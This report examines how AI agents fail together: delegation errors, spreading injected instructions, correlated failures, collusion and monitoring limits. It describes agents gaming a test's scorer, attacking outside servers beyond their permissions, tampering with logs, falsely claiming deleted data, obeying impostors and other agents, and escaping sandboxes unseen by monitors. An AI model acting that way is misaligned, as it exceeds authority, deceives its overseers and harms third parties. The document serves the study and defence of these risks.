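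Over the following days the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. They obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its products or customer data. Its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, more than two months after the first message and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

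METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, separately investigated only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had set. They found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then worked for days to make the scoring software accept it. The agents also tried to tamper with logs, which makes METR's earlier finding about evidence in logs less reassuring.

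The agents gained nothing by this. They had inferred from public documents that the scorer would check how they found each answer, but OpenAI's version did not. Many kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct answer. The difficulty of the test probably contributed. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

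In this incident, agents also took instructions from each other, with no person involved. When one agent asked the others to hold off while it prepared its next step, they reasoned that they should wait for its permission. Another agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

AISI's incident, Anthropic's four and OpenAI's all happened in hacking tests with safeguards reduced or switched off. A purchasing agent has a much easier job and isn't asked to break into anything, so these cases are weak evidence of how often a business agent would behave this way. They do show that some capable agents can behave this way, and that they don't always stop when they notice that an action is unauthorised.

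### Why more reviewers are not enough

A human reviewer stopped the malicious code in AISI's case, but having people check more of what agents do is difficult because agents take so many actions.

If a hypothetical firm had 1,000 agents and each took 200 consequential actions a day, such as making payments or changing records, there would be 200,000 actions to check daily. A reviewer who spent one minute on each could check 480 in eight hours, so the firm would need about 417 reviewers. Employing one reviewer for every two or three agents would cancel much of the saving from using agents.

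If the firm checks a random 1% of actions, it needs only about four reviewers. But if one action in 10,000 is harmful, 20 harmful actions occur every day, and the reviewers see one every five days on average. Over those five days, the other 99 go through unchecked.

This assumes that a reviewer recognises every harmful action. The last column of the table instead uses 13.6%, the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of Claude Code.

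| Share of actions checked | Reviewers needed | Harmful actions reviewers see | Harmful actions reviewers stop, at 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 417 | 20 a day | About 3 a day |
| A random 10% | 42 | 2 a day | About 1 every 4 days |
| A random 1% | 4 | 1 every 5 days | About 1 every 37 days |

Professional reviewers would probably do better than those testers, but a minute is not long to understand an action at the end of a delegation chain. A reviewer who sees "confirm the twelve-month standing order" would have to trace the idea back through two agents to learn that it came from the supplier.

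### How much automated monitors help

A sensible firm would start with large payments, deletions and anything it could not undo, rather than review a random 1% of actions. Suppose software picks out the riskiest 1% of the invented firm's actions, and these include half of the harmful ones. The same four reviewers would then see ten harmful actions a day, fifty times as many as with a random 1%. They would also see 1,990 harmless ones, and the testers in Anthropic's study became less careful after far fewer requests.

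AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that triggers either a human review or an automatic safeguard, such as blocking the action. The monitor is often another language model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. If a monitor blocked 89% of harmful actions, as the reviewing model did in Anthropic's study, about two of the invented firm's twenty a day would get through, even with no human reviewers. But the commands in that study were plainly dangerous, and a model might well be worse at catching an unwise purchase.

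Models can also review far more transcripts than people can. After the four incidents in its partner's tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. A person spending one minute on each of the 481 million transcripts would need about a million eight-hour days.

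Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which agents also had internet access. That set included an incident from January, which Anthropic found only in August. OpenAI also failed to act on what it knew, since people there had seen the message board in May and the activity continued into July. At AISI, general security monitoring detected the agent after it had been active for up to three days, because the institute had no monitor watching the test itself. AISI has since added one, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

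Organisations can fix these failures of coverage and response. A harder problem is that newer models are becoming more difficult to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that monitors depend on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected.

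One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor something to read. A Chinese news summary of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to, but they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figure for how often it happens in normal use.

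A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor even when no one has told the model to hide anything. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Mythos 5's invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that accepted its claim that the targets were simulated might have let the attack continue.

AISI also tested a monitor with access only to an agent's actions by asking models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of its attempts, as 凤凰网科技 reports, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Another recent model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

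The monitor still caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful. But AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. A firm that relies on a monitor would need to retest it whenever the firm's agents get a new model, because the detection rate measured on the old model may be too high for the new one.

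## How do errors and attacks spread from agent to agent?

A firm can watch each of its agents closely and still miss a failure that starts with one agent and does damage through another. A *cascade* is a failure that spreads because one agent's output becomes another agent's input. It can carry a mistake down a delegation chain or a harmful instruction through a whole population of agents. Agents can also fail at the same time without any contact, because they share a model or a design. A firm that looks only at the messages between its agents won't anticipate this kind of failure, called *correlated failure*.

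### Errors along a delegation chain

Suppose each hand-off in a chain preserves the meaning of an instruction with probability p. If the hand-offs succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that the instruction survives n of them is

pⁿ

With p = 0.98, an instruction survives ten hand-offs about 82% of the time and fifty about 36% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to a 3% loss at each step, for a cumulative loss of 14.1% after five agents and 26.3% after ten. The retailer's purchase involves three hand-offs before an order goes out (from the manager to the purchasing agent, then to the sourcing subagent, then to the ordering subagent), so at 98% per hand-off it would go right about 94% of the time. Two agents can reach fifty hand-offs by passing a long job back and forth.

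Checking helps a great deal. If a check at each step catches and corrects a share c of the errors, the chance of survival becomes

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ

When the catch rate c is 80%, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of completing fifty hand-offs without an uncaught error rises from 36% to about 82%. A single check at the end with the same catch rate would do slightly better in this calculation, at 87%. But it would come after the agents had acted on the mistake, and the checker would need to know what the manager originally asked for.

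The independence assumption often fails, sometimes in the firm's favour. Errors may cluster in instructions that are hard to understand. In the extreme case, 2% of instructions always go wrong and the rest never do, so 98% are carried out correctly however long the chain is. Later agents can also correct earlier errors. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the formula as a coarse upper bound on failure, not a law that holds for every chain.

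Other departures make things worse. A checker that runs on the same model as the agents may miss the errors they miss, which would make its 80% catch rate too optimistic. The loss per step can also grow along the chain if each agent works from the previous agent's summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models from two providers in 56 invented worlds with known facts, so the researchers could grade each hand-over note fact by fact. Every model lost information. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, and it disappeared when the agent wrote each summary from the original record. A firm could adopt that remedy cheaply for its own agents, but a supplier's agent normally can't read the retailer's records.

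*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated delegated work across 52 professional fields and found that even the best models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over a long workflow. The errors were few but severe, and nothing flagged them as they built up. The experiment modelled a user delegating to a language model, not agents delegating to one another, and newer models have appeared since April. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) cites work by Ao and colleagues in which the accuracy of delegated pipelines collapsed within five stages.

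The information lost between agents can include the fact that a task failed. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an orchestrator that told a subagent to look up GDP growth on the World Bank's website. The site's rules for automated visitors blocked the subagent, which did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked too. This only wasted effort, but in a chain of agents that pays suppliers, an unreported failure could lead to a second payment.

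### Harmful instructions that spread like an infection

An honest error usually fades or stays in its own chain. A harmful instruction can do more if the agents that accept it also pass it on. Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with a number called R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For agents, a simple version is

R = contacts per day × chance of transmission per contact × days until detection

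"Detection" here means finding the affected agent and stopping it. If an agent contacts eight others a day, passes the instruction on in 5% of contacts and runs for five days before anyone stops it, then R = 8 × 0.05 × 5 = 2. One affected agent leads to two, then four, and the tenth round alone adds 1,024. When R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last. At R = 0.8, an outbreak reaches about five agents on average, counting the first.

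| Change to the example | R |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Contacts fall from 8 to 3 a day | 0.75 |
| Chance of transmission falls from 5% to 2% | 0.8 |
| Detection takes 2 days instead of 5 | 0.8 |
| Any one of the three halves | 1 |
| Any two of the three halve | 0.5 |

Because the three factors multiply, a firm can make up for weakness in one with strength in another. For the same reason, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) points out, making agents ten times more resistant achieves nothing if each message also reaches ten times as many of them. On a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model the paper compares crosses the threshold once there are more than ten agents.

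Simulations in 2024, including Agent Smith and Prompt Infection, showed that a harmful input could copy itself through a population of agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens by planting ideas in teams of six coding agents, each idea designed to spread from agent to agent. Some ideas were benign, such as a devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans. In one run with the whale idea, agents abandoned their assignment and began writing software to translate whale calls.

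The harmful ideas spread less well. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were susceptible to the idea of AI supremacy, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were immune. Adoption was also low when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass the idea to the rest. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost totally immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", which seems fair because the warning is so easy to add, although the protection depends on someone adding it.

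They also ran chains of up to ten brief meetings between pairs of agents, and the software erased each conversation afterward. The ideas often changed along the way, much as instructions do in a delegation chain. In one chain, an argument for American dominance turned into concern for the stability of the agents' Linux servers, but the altered version kept spreading just as well. An error rate that would ruin a purchase order may therefore do little to stop an idea from spreading, because only the part that makes agents pass it on has to survive.

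R also changes during an outbreak. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that R fell below 1 in a simulated population as uninfected agents ran out, so total infections grew at a roughly steady pace instead of accelerating. A few agents did most of the spreading. In one run, 20 of the 23 infected agents traced back to a single agent. An average R of 2 can therefore mean that many infections spread no further while a few spread widely. Protecting the agents that others read most may help more than protecting every agent slightly.

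*AgentWorm* (2026) gives a much more alarming estimate, with a version of R between 21 and 32. Its model assumes that each agent contacts five others per cycle and that people or software clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle. R is this high largely because clean-up is so slow. By the same formula, cleaning up half the infected agents per cycle would bring R down to between about 1.6 and 2.4. The infection would still spread, but better detection might stop it. The model also assumes that all agents are equally connected, which the superspreading in *Share-Borne AI Virus* contradicts. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives some support for using epidemic models. It found that a simple one fitted the spread it measured, though only in networks of five agents over five rounds.

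Harmful behavior can spread from agent to agent without an attacker. The OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July 2026 were helping one another cheat on a test, and Greenblatt describes the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of that effort. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the board handed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which then assigned jobs to the others. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate episode in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, including answers and ways around restrictions.

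Wu and colleagues at Tencent wanted to explain how so many agents could misbehave when they rarely do so alone. They built 20 test scenarios and ran them on four model configurations. The agents did something harmful in 0–5% of cases on normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases when they inherited work that another agent had already started in an unsafe way. That rate was also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked for the same harmful result directly, so an agent may continue harmful work that it would refuse to start.

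The researchers do not claim to have shown a cascade. They used a modified model to produce the unsafe work, inserted it themselves, and did not test whether the recipient would pass it on. Twenty scenarios are also too few to measure how often an agent goes wrong unprompted. But the researchers did find one route by which a cascade could spread: in a public testing tool with its default settings, two runs that were supposed to be separate could exchange information. Cutting the network connection closed that route without stopping the work. For agents that don't need to communicate, this reduces "contacts per day" to zero.

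"Days until detection" is the factor researchers have studied least. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of the system under threat and how quickly the threat acts. Only 6.3% of the entries concerned threats at the multi-agent level or above that build up across sessions or lie dormant. No benchmark in the survey tested for slow threats of any kind. Chu did the sorting alone, and the search ended in April 2026, so the exact share is uncertain. Detection is even harder between organisations because, as Reid and colleagues observe, some failures between agents are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

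### Agents that fail together without contact

A hypothetical retailer has 100 purchasing agents. Each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and each failure costs $1,000. The agents could fail independently, or they could be perfect copies facing the same conditions, so that either all of them fail or none do.

| | 100 independent agents | 100 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per day | $1,000 | $1,000 |
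| Days with no failure | 37% | 99% |
| Days with more than five failures | About 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 100 |
| Worst loss to plan for | A little over $5,000, about once in five years | $100,000, three or four times a year |

The average loss is the same for the copies and the independent agents, but on most days the copies look better. A manager who tried the copies for a month would probably see no failures. The independent agents would fail about once a day, which is annoying but gives the firm regular practice at catching and fixing mistakes.

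Real agents fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures (0 for independent agents, 1 for perfect copies), the standard deviation of the number of failures per day is

√( n p(1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

where n is now the number of agents and p the chance that one fails. For the retailer this is about 1 failure when ρ = 0 and about 10 when ρ = 1. Even at ρ = 0.1 it is 3.3, because with 100 agents there are a great many pairs. Adding more agents spreads the risk of independent failures but does little about the shared part.

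Agents that run on the same model can still behave differently, because they receive different tasks and instructions and most models' output is partly random. The danger is a problem that affects all of them at once, such as a faulty model update or a new form of invoice that the model consistently misreads. If all the agents run on one susceptible model, there are also no resistant agents to slow the spread of an infection. On the other hand, a firm that standardises on one model can choose the most reliable one and correct a fault everywhere with a single change. Standardising makes sense if failures are small and frequent, but not if one failure across all the agents could ruin the firm.

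It is still unclear how strongly the failures of business agents correlate, and a firm cannot find out by testing its agents one at a time. The closest evidence comes from a small live experiment in which some of the agents shared a model.

### Agents of Chaos

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents on live servers. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe sixteen cases in *Agents of Chaos*. Four of the agents, called Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with openly available weights. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. All six used OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a model a memory, a schedule and access to messaging.

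Each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine, which ran day and night. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its standing instructions. Each agent had an owner with authority over it, but other people could also write to it. The agents first sent greetings to members of the lab. The team then let the researchers try whatever they liked and encouraged them to be adversarial.

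Many of the failures involved one agent and one person who was not its owner:

- Ash disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret, then reported that the secret was gone. The message was still on the mail provider's server.
- Ash gave a researcher records of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him.
- Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number, but disclosed it when the researcher requested the whole email instead.
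- Doug and Mira, in separate conversations, each kept an ever-growing file on a researcher without telling their owner. Her large attachments then put the email server out of action.
- Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects stopped partway with an "unknown error" from the model's provider.
- After Ash had named people in a public post without their consent, one of them pressed it for amends until it deleted records and agreed to leave the server. Its owner told it to stay, and it did.
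- An impostor posing as Ash's owner got it to delete its memory and hand over administrative control, although it had caught the same impostor in another channel.

In one case, the agents Ash and Flux replied to each other for about an hour on a researcher's instruction and designed a coordination system nobody had asked for. In another conversation, Flux treated its own messages as those of a twin and began posting its source code to compare it with the twin's. Another agent, Doug, taught an agent named Mira to download research papers, and the two worked out why Doug's first instructions failed on Mira's machine. This was useful, but Doug could have passed on bad advice in the same way.

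In a more worrying case, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules that he could later change. Under the altered rules, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the chat server. It refused about half the time at first, but complied every time once he reworded the request. Ash also shared the rules with Jarvis without being told to. This is one step of the kind of spread that R describes, and the study records no further steps. In a test after the two weeks, Ash believed someone posing as its owner and emailed a false accusation about a named person to all its contacts.

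The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to send a malicious message to other agents, even when the request was varied more than 14 times. Ash refused to forge an email's sender, and Jarvis refused to alter stored emails. Doug noticed that a researcher was making the same suspicious request to it and Mira, and warned Mira, which had already complied. Mira then announced a stricter policy, but the researchers found no lasting record of it in Mira's memory, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation. The exchange still shows that agents can pass on warnings as well as bad instructions.

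In another case, Doug and Mira both rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They were right, and one of them praised the "good redundancy". But both had checked the claim by asking the Discord account that was supposedly compromised. If the warning had been true, both would have made the same mistake. Their shared model may have led both agents to this flawed check, but they also had the same owner and discussed the email with each other, so we can't tell whether this was correlated failure or influence. Quinn's interrupted answers are a clearer example of a shared weakness, since any agent that used the same provider could presumably run into the same error.

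Shapira and colleagues set out to show that failures were possible, not to measure how often they occur. They did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so their results cannot give a failure rate. The set-up was also looser than a careful firm's would be. According to OpenClaw's security advice, its agents are not meant to serve several users, and the researchers gave them wider access than the default. The agents also rarely started work on their own, and people prompted most of what they did.

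### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance* (2026), a Reuters article based on the exchange's initial report, gives the sequence of events.

In June, an employee on the Binance team that develops wallets, the software holding customers' currency, downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team. In September, a second engineer installed malicious code after a fake job interview. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' machines. They began moving the currency nine days later and were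 still taking it nearly four hours after the first theft. Binance froze about $2.85 billion and said it would repay its customers.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element of the hack was the victim's own AI. The other techniques were familiar, he said, and "none of it required a model". He thinks most cybersecurity experts have been asking since 2023 what hackers can do with AI models, while few have asked what hackers can do with the AI tools that companies use. He calls this the first large incident on the public record to raise the second question.

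Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious behaviour on video calls, so he has a commercial reason to stress the fake interview. His point about the AI tool is somewhat more persuasive because it helps his business less. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, places more emphasis on how AI helps attackers, according to remarks he made at the Oxford Union, which Ingham (2026) reports in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*. Both could be right, since Zhao was describing the industry and Segal was describing one theft.

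People planned the theft over months, and in the published sequence the AI tool helped them get from one compromised computer to two more. This was not the kind of cascade that researchers have simulated, but that step took the attackers to the developers whose access they needed. An internal tool that many employees trust and that can act on many machines has many contacts, and an attacker who controls it does not have to compromise each machine separately.

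## What can go wrong when every agent does what it was told?

Most of the failures described so far began with a mistake, an attacker or an agent that went beyond its instructions. Agents can also do harm together when each is competent and obedient, because sensible instructions for each agent do not guarantee a good result for the group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into three kinds. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, conflict is the same failure among agents whose goals differ, and collusion is unwanted cooperation, usually at someone else's expense.

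### Miscoordination

Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent creates two sourcing subagents, one for cleaning products and one for kitchen supplies. Both find that dish soap is running low, and each orders 2,000 bottles. Each subagent was authorised to place its order, and either order alone would have been right, but together they leave the store with twice the soap it needs. If each subagent had instead left the soap to the other, the store would have run out.

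Neither subagent gains anything from this, so a single message between them would fix it. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another, and to last longest where agents have to act in a split second or cannot communicate. The agents also have to realise that they need to coordinate, which neither did in the soap example.

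In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models are old, and the researchers picked rules that were bound to clash, so the failure rate is weak evidence about real traffic. But businesses also have clashing conventions. One firm's agent might treat silence as acceptance of an offer while another's treats it as refusal.

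### Conflict

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" more broadly than usual, to mean any outcome among agents with partly different goals where some alternative would have left at least one party better off and nobody worse off. This includes wars, but also the failure to agree on a sale that would have benefited both buyer and seller.

Suppose an order costs the supplier $10,000 to deliver and is worth $16,000 to the retailer. Any price in between would benefit both firms, and they would share a gain of $6,000. The supplier tells its sales agent to accept no less than $14,000, and the retailer tells its sourcing subagent to pay no more than $12,000. Both agents follow their instructions, so they make no deal and the firms lose the $6,000 gain.

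Each firm had a reason to set a tough limit. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite an old result in economics that a principal often does better by sending a negotiator who is less eager than the principal to reach agreement. It is hard to find a human employee with exactly the right degree of stubbornness, but a firm could in theory set an agent's preferences however it likes. Hadfield and Koh suggest that if both sides do this, they could end up in a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade. A firm that kept losing sales would presumably relax its limits, so the danger seems greater in one-off deals, where neither side can learn from earlier failures.

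Agents can also come into conflict over something that many people share. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If everyone's assistant did this, the restaurants would be fully booked but half empty. Hammond and colleagues also describe GovSim, a benchmark that tested how 15 language models shared a fishery, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

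The stakes would be higher between states. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, imagine two states that use agents for cyberattack and cyberdefence. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks succeed more often, and the defending agent learns that striking back works better than blocking. The agents escalate the conflict, although neither government chose to.

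### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Collusion can happen without a meeting or a message. Suppose two suppliers sell similar soap to the retailer, and each has told its sales agent to maximise the firm's profit.

Each agent earns 10 per period if both charge a high price, and 6 if both charge a low price. An agent that undercuts the other earns 14 for one period, but then the other responds and prices stay low for good. Undercutting therefore earns an agent 4 more in the first period and 4 less in every later one.

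Whether this is worthwhile depends on δ, the weight an agent gives to the next period's profit compared with this period's. Profit two periods ahead has a weight of δ², and so on. Keeping the price high is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth

14 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

The high price is at least as profitable when

δ ≥ (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = 0.5

At δ = 0.8, for example, keeping the price high is worth 50 and undercutting is worth 38, so the agent keeps the price high. At δ = 0.4, the values are about 16.7 and 18, so the agent undercuts.

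A "period" here is the time a rival takes to notice a price cut and respond. Faster repricing makes the period shorter, which raises δ because less can change before the next one begins. Suppose there is a 20% chance each month that something ends the rivalry, such as a new competitor entering the market. Leaving interest aside, the weights would be:

| Time until the rival responds | δ | Can high prices last? |
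|---|---|---|
| Four months | 0.41 | No |
| One month | 0.80 | Yes |
| One day | 0.99 | Yes |

With daily repricing, an agent that undercuts the other earns more for one day, then faces a long period of low prices. To keep prices high, each agent only has to see the other's prices and predict that the other will match a cut. Neither agent messages the other or disobeys its supplier, and both act as profit-maximising agents should. The retailer's sourcing subagent compares two genuine quotes and picks the cheaper one, so nothing looks wrong there either.

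The condition shows only that high prices can last. Two agents that always charge the low price can also stay there indefinitely. The threshold of 0.5 depends on a very harsh response to undercutting. If prices recovered after two periods, δ would have to be at least 0.62, and if they recovered after one, undercutting would always be profitable. Both agents have to meet the condition, so one impatient seller is enough to bring prices down.

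This last point matters because, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) observes, earlier studies typically assume identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Real competitors use different models, prompts and information. But high prices may not require the threat of a price war. In Brown and MacKay's model in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, all firms can obtain higher prices when only one adopts better pricing technology. If every firm uses fast automated pricing, prices can reach collusive levels without traditional collusive strategies.

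### Evidence from petrol stations and pricing experiments

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

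In a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), put the average increase in margins at about 15%, and at almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted algorithmic pricing. (Hammond and colleagues cite 9% and 28%, which come from an earlier draft.) A station's margin is the part of the price above its wholesale cost, so a 40% rise on a margin of 10 cents a litre would add 4 cents a litre to the price.

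Stations do not announce which software they use, so the researchers had to infer it. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, how it reacted to oil prices, and how it reacted to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four changed within four weeks, and roughly 20% of stations met that test. Station owners who expected higher profits might have been more willing to adopt, so the researchers based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software.

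Where every station had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the threat that keeps prices high in the pricing game. But the researchers could not tell whether competing stations used the same software, and they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software firm.

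Software may also settle on high prices for a less strategic reason. Hadfield and Koh cite work suggesting that learning algorithms stop trying some strategies too early and so get stuck at prices that soften competition. A regulator who looked only for threats and retaliation would miss this kind of pricing.

The German software did not use language models. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), earlier pricing algorithms often needed long training and competitors could exploit them, whereas a language model can work in many markets from plain-language instructions. Independent agents kept prices above the competitive level in laboratory experiments cited by Hadfield and Koh, including a 2024 study of language models by Fish and colleagues. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models and concluded that monitoring their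 written reasoning is not enough to prevent such pricing. These experiments simulated markets with few sellers, so they cannot show whether real customers are paying more.

Competing sellers can also be connected through a common supplier. According to Clark and Ershov, renters and others filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software helps American landlords set rents. The plaintiffs claimed that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. Hadfield and Koh raise a similar possibility, that a developer could profit by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high together.

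Competition law has mostly focused on communication between firms. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that a firm adopting pricing software independently would not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if prices then rose. If two suppliers' agents kept soap prices high, as in the game, the retailer might have nobody to sue.

### Experiments with agent marketplaces

Buying agents can also make a market work badly. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) presents an open-source simulation in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses. Its experiments test whether customers end up better off than in other kinds of market, and whether agents choose well when a search returns many sellers. They also test whether fake credentials, psychological persuasion or planted instructions distort the outcome, and whether agents favour some offers because of the order in which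 they arrive. If agents usually took the first acceptable offer, they would break no instruction, but sellers would have a reason to compete on speed instead of price.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), simulated buyers appear to have concentrated on fewer sellers than people did in a comparable 2011 experiment. If real agents did the same, a few sellers could gain a great deal of market power without being much better than the rest.

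Hadfield and Koh explain when such quirks matter. An agent that shops for someone will sometimes misjudge what that person wants. These mistakes largely cancel out, and prices still reflect what people want, if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and not skewed in any one direction, but they add up when many agents lean towards the same marketplace.

### Seven conditions that make failures more likely

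Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors that can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion. The factors overlap, and the list may be incomplete. The examples here are invented.

| Risk factor | What it means | Example from the retailer's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another does not | The sales agent knows that the soap is about to be discontinued, and the sourcing subagent doesn't |
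| Network effects | A small change to some agents or connections changes how the whole group behaves | A popular price-comparison agent drops a supplier, and hundreds of buyers switch on the same day |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents with bad traits | Suppliers keep the sales agents that earn the most, including some that mislead customers |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop | Purchasing agents see stock running short and order extra, which makes the shortage worse |
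| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe | The supplier would give a discount for prompt payment but can't rely on the retailer's agent to pay on time |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | One agent tracks rivals' stock and another sets prices, so together they can raise prices whenever a rival runs out |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new opportunities for attackers | A fraudulent order goes through because no single agent sees enough of it to object |

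Several factors can contribute to a single failure. For example, missing information might cause a misunderstanding between two agents, a feedback loop might escalate it, and the agents might then be unable to settle it because neither can make a promise the other believes.

### The 2010 flash crash

Feedback loops can form between very simple programs. In 2011 two pricing bots on Amazon, each reacting to the other, raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. That was harmless, but automated traders had taken part in a much more serious episode on 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, then recovered most of it almost as fast.

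The official account is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's (CFTC) *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Staff of the CFTC and another American regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released its findings in September 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its sequence of events at length in *The Flash Crash*.

The market was already volatile and short of buyers at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund group started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. Other traders bought the futures and sold shares at the same time, which spread the selling pressure to the stock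 market.

Over the next 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts while prices fell rapidly. Its target depended on trading volume, so it sold faster when others traded more. By 2:45:28 buyers' standing orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the futures price stabilised and soon began to recover.

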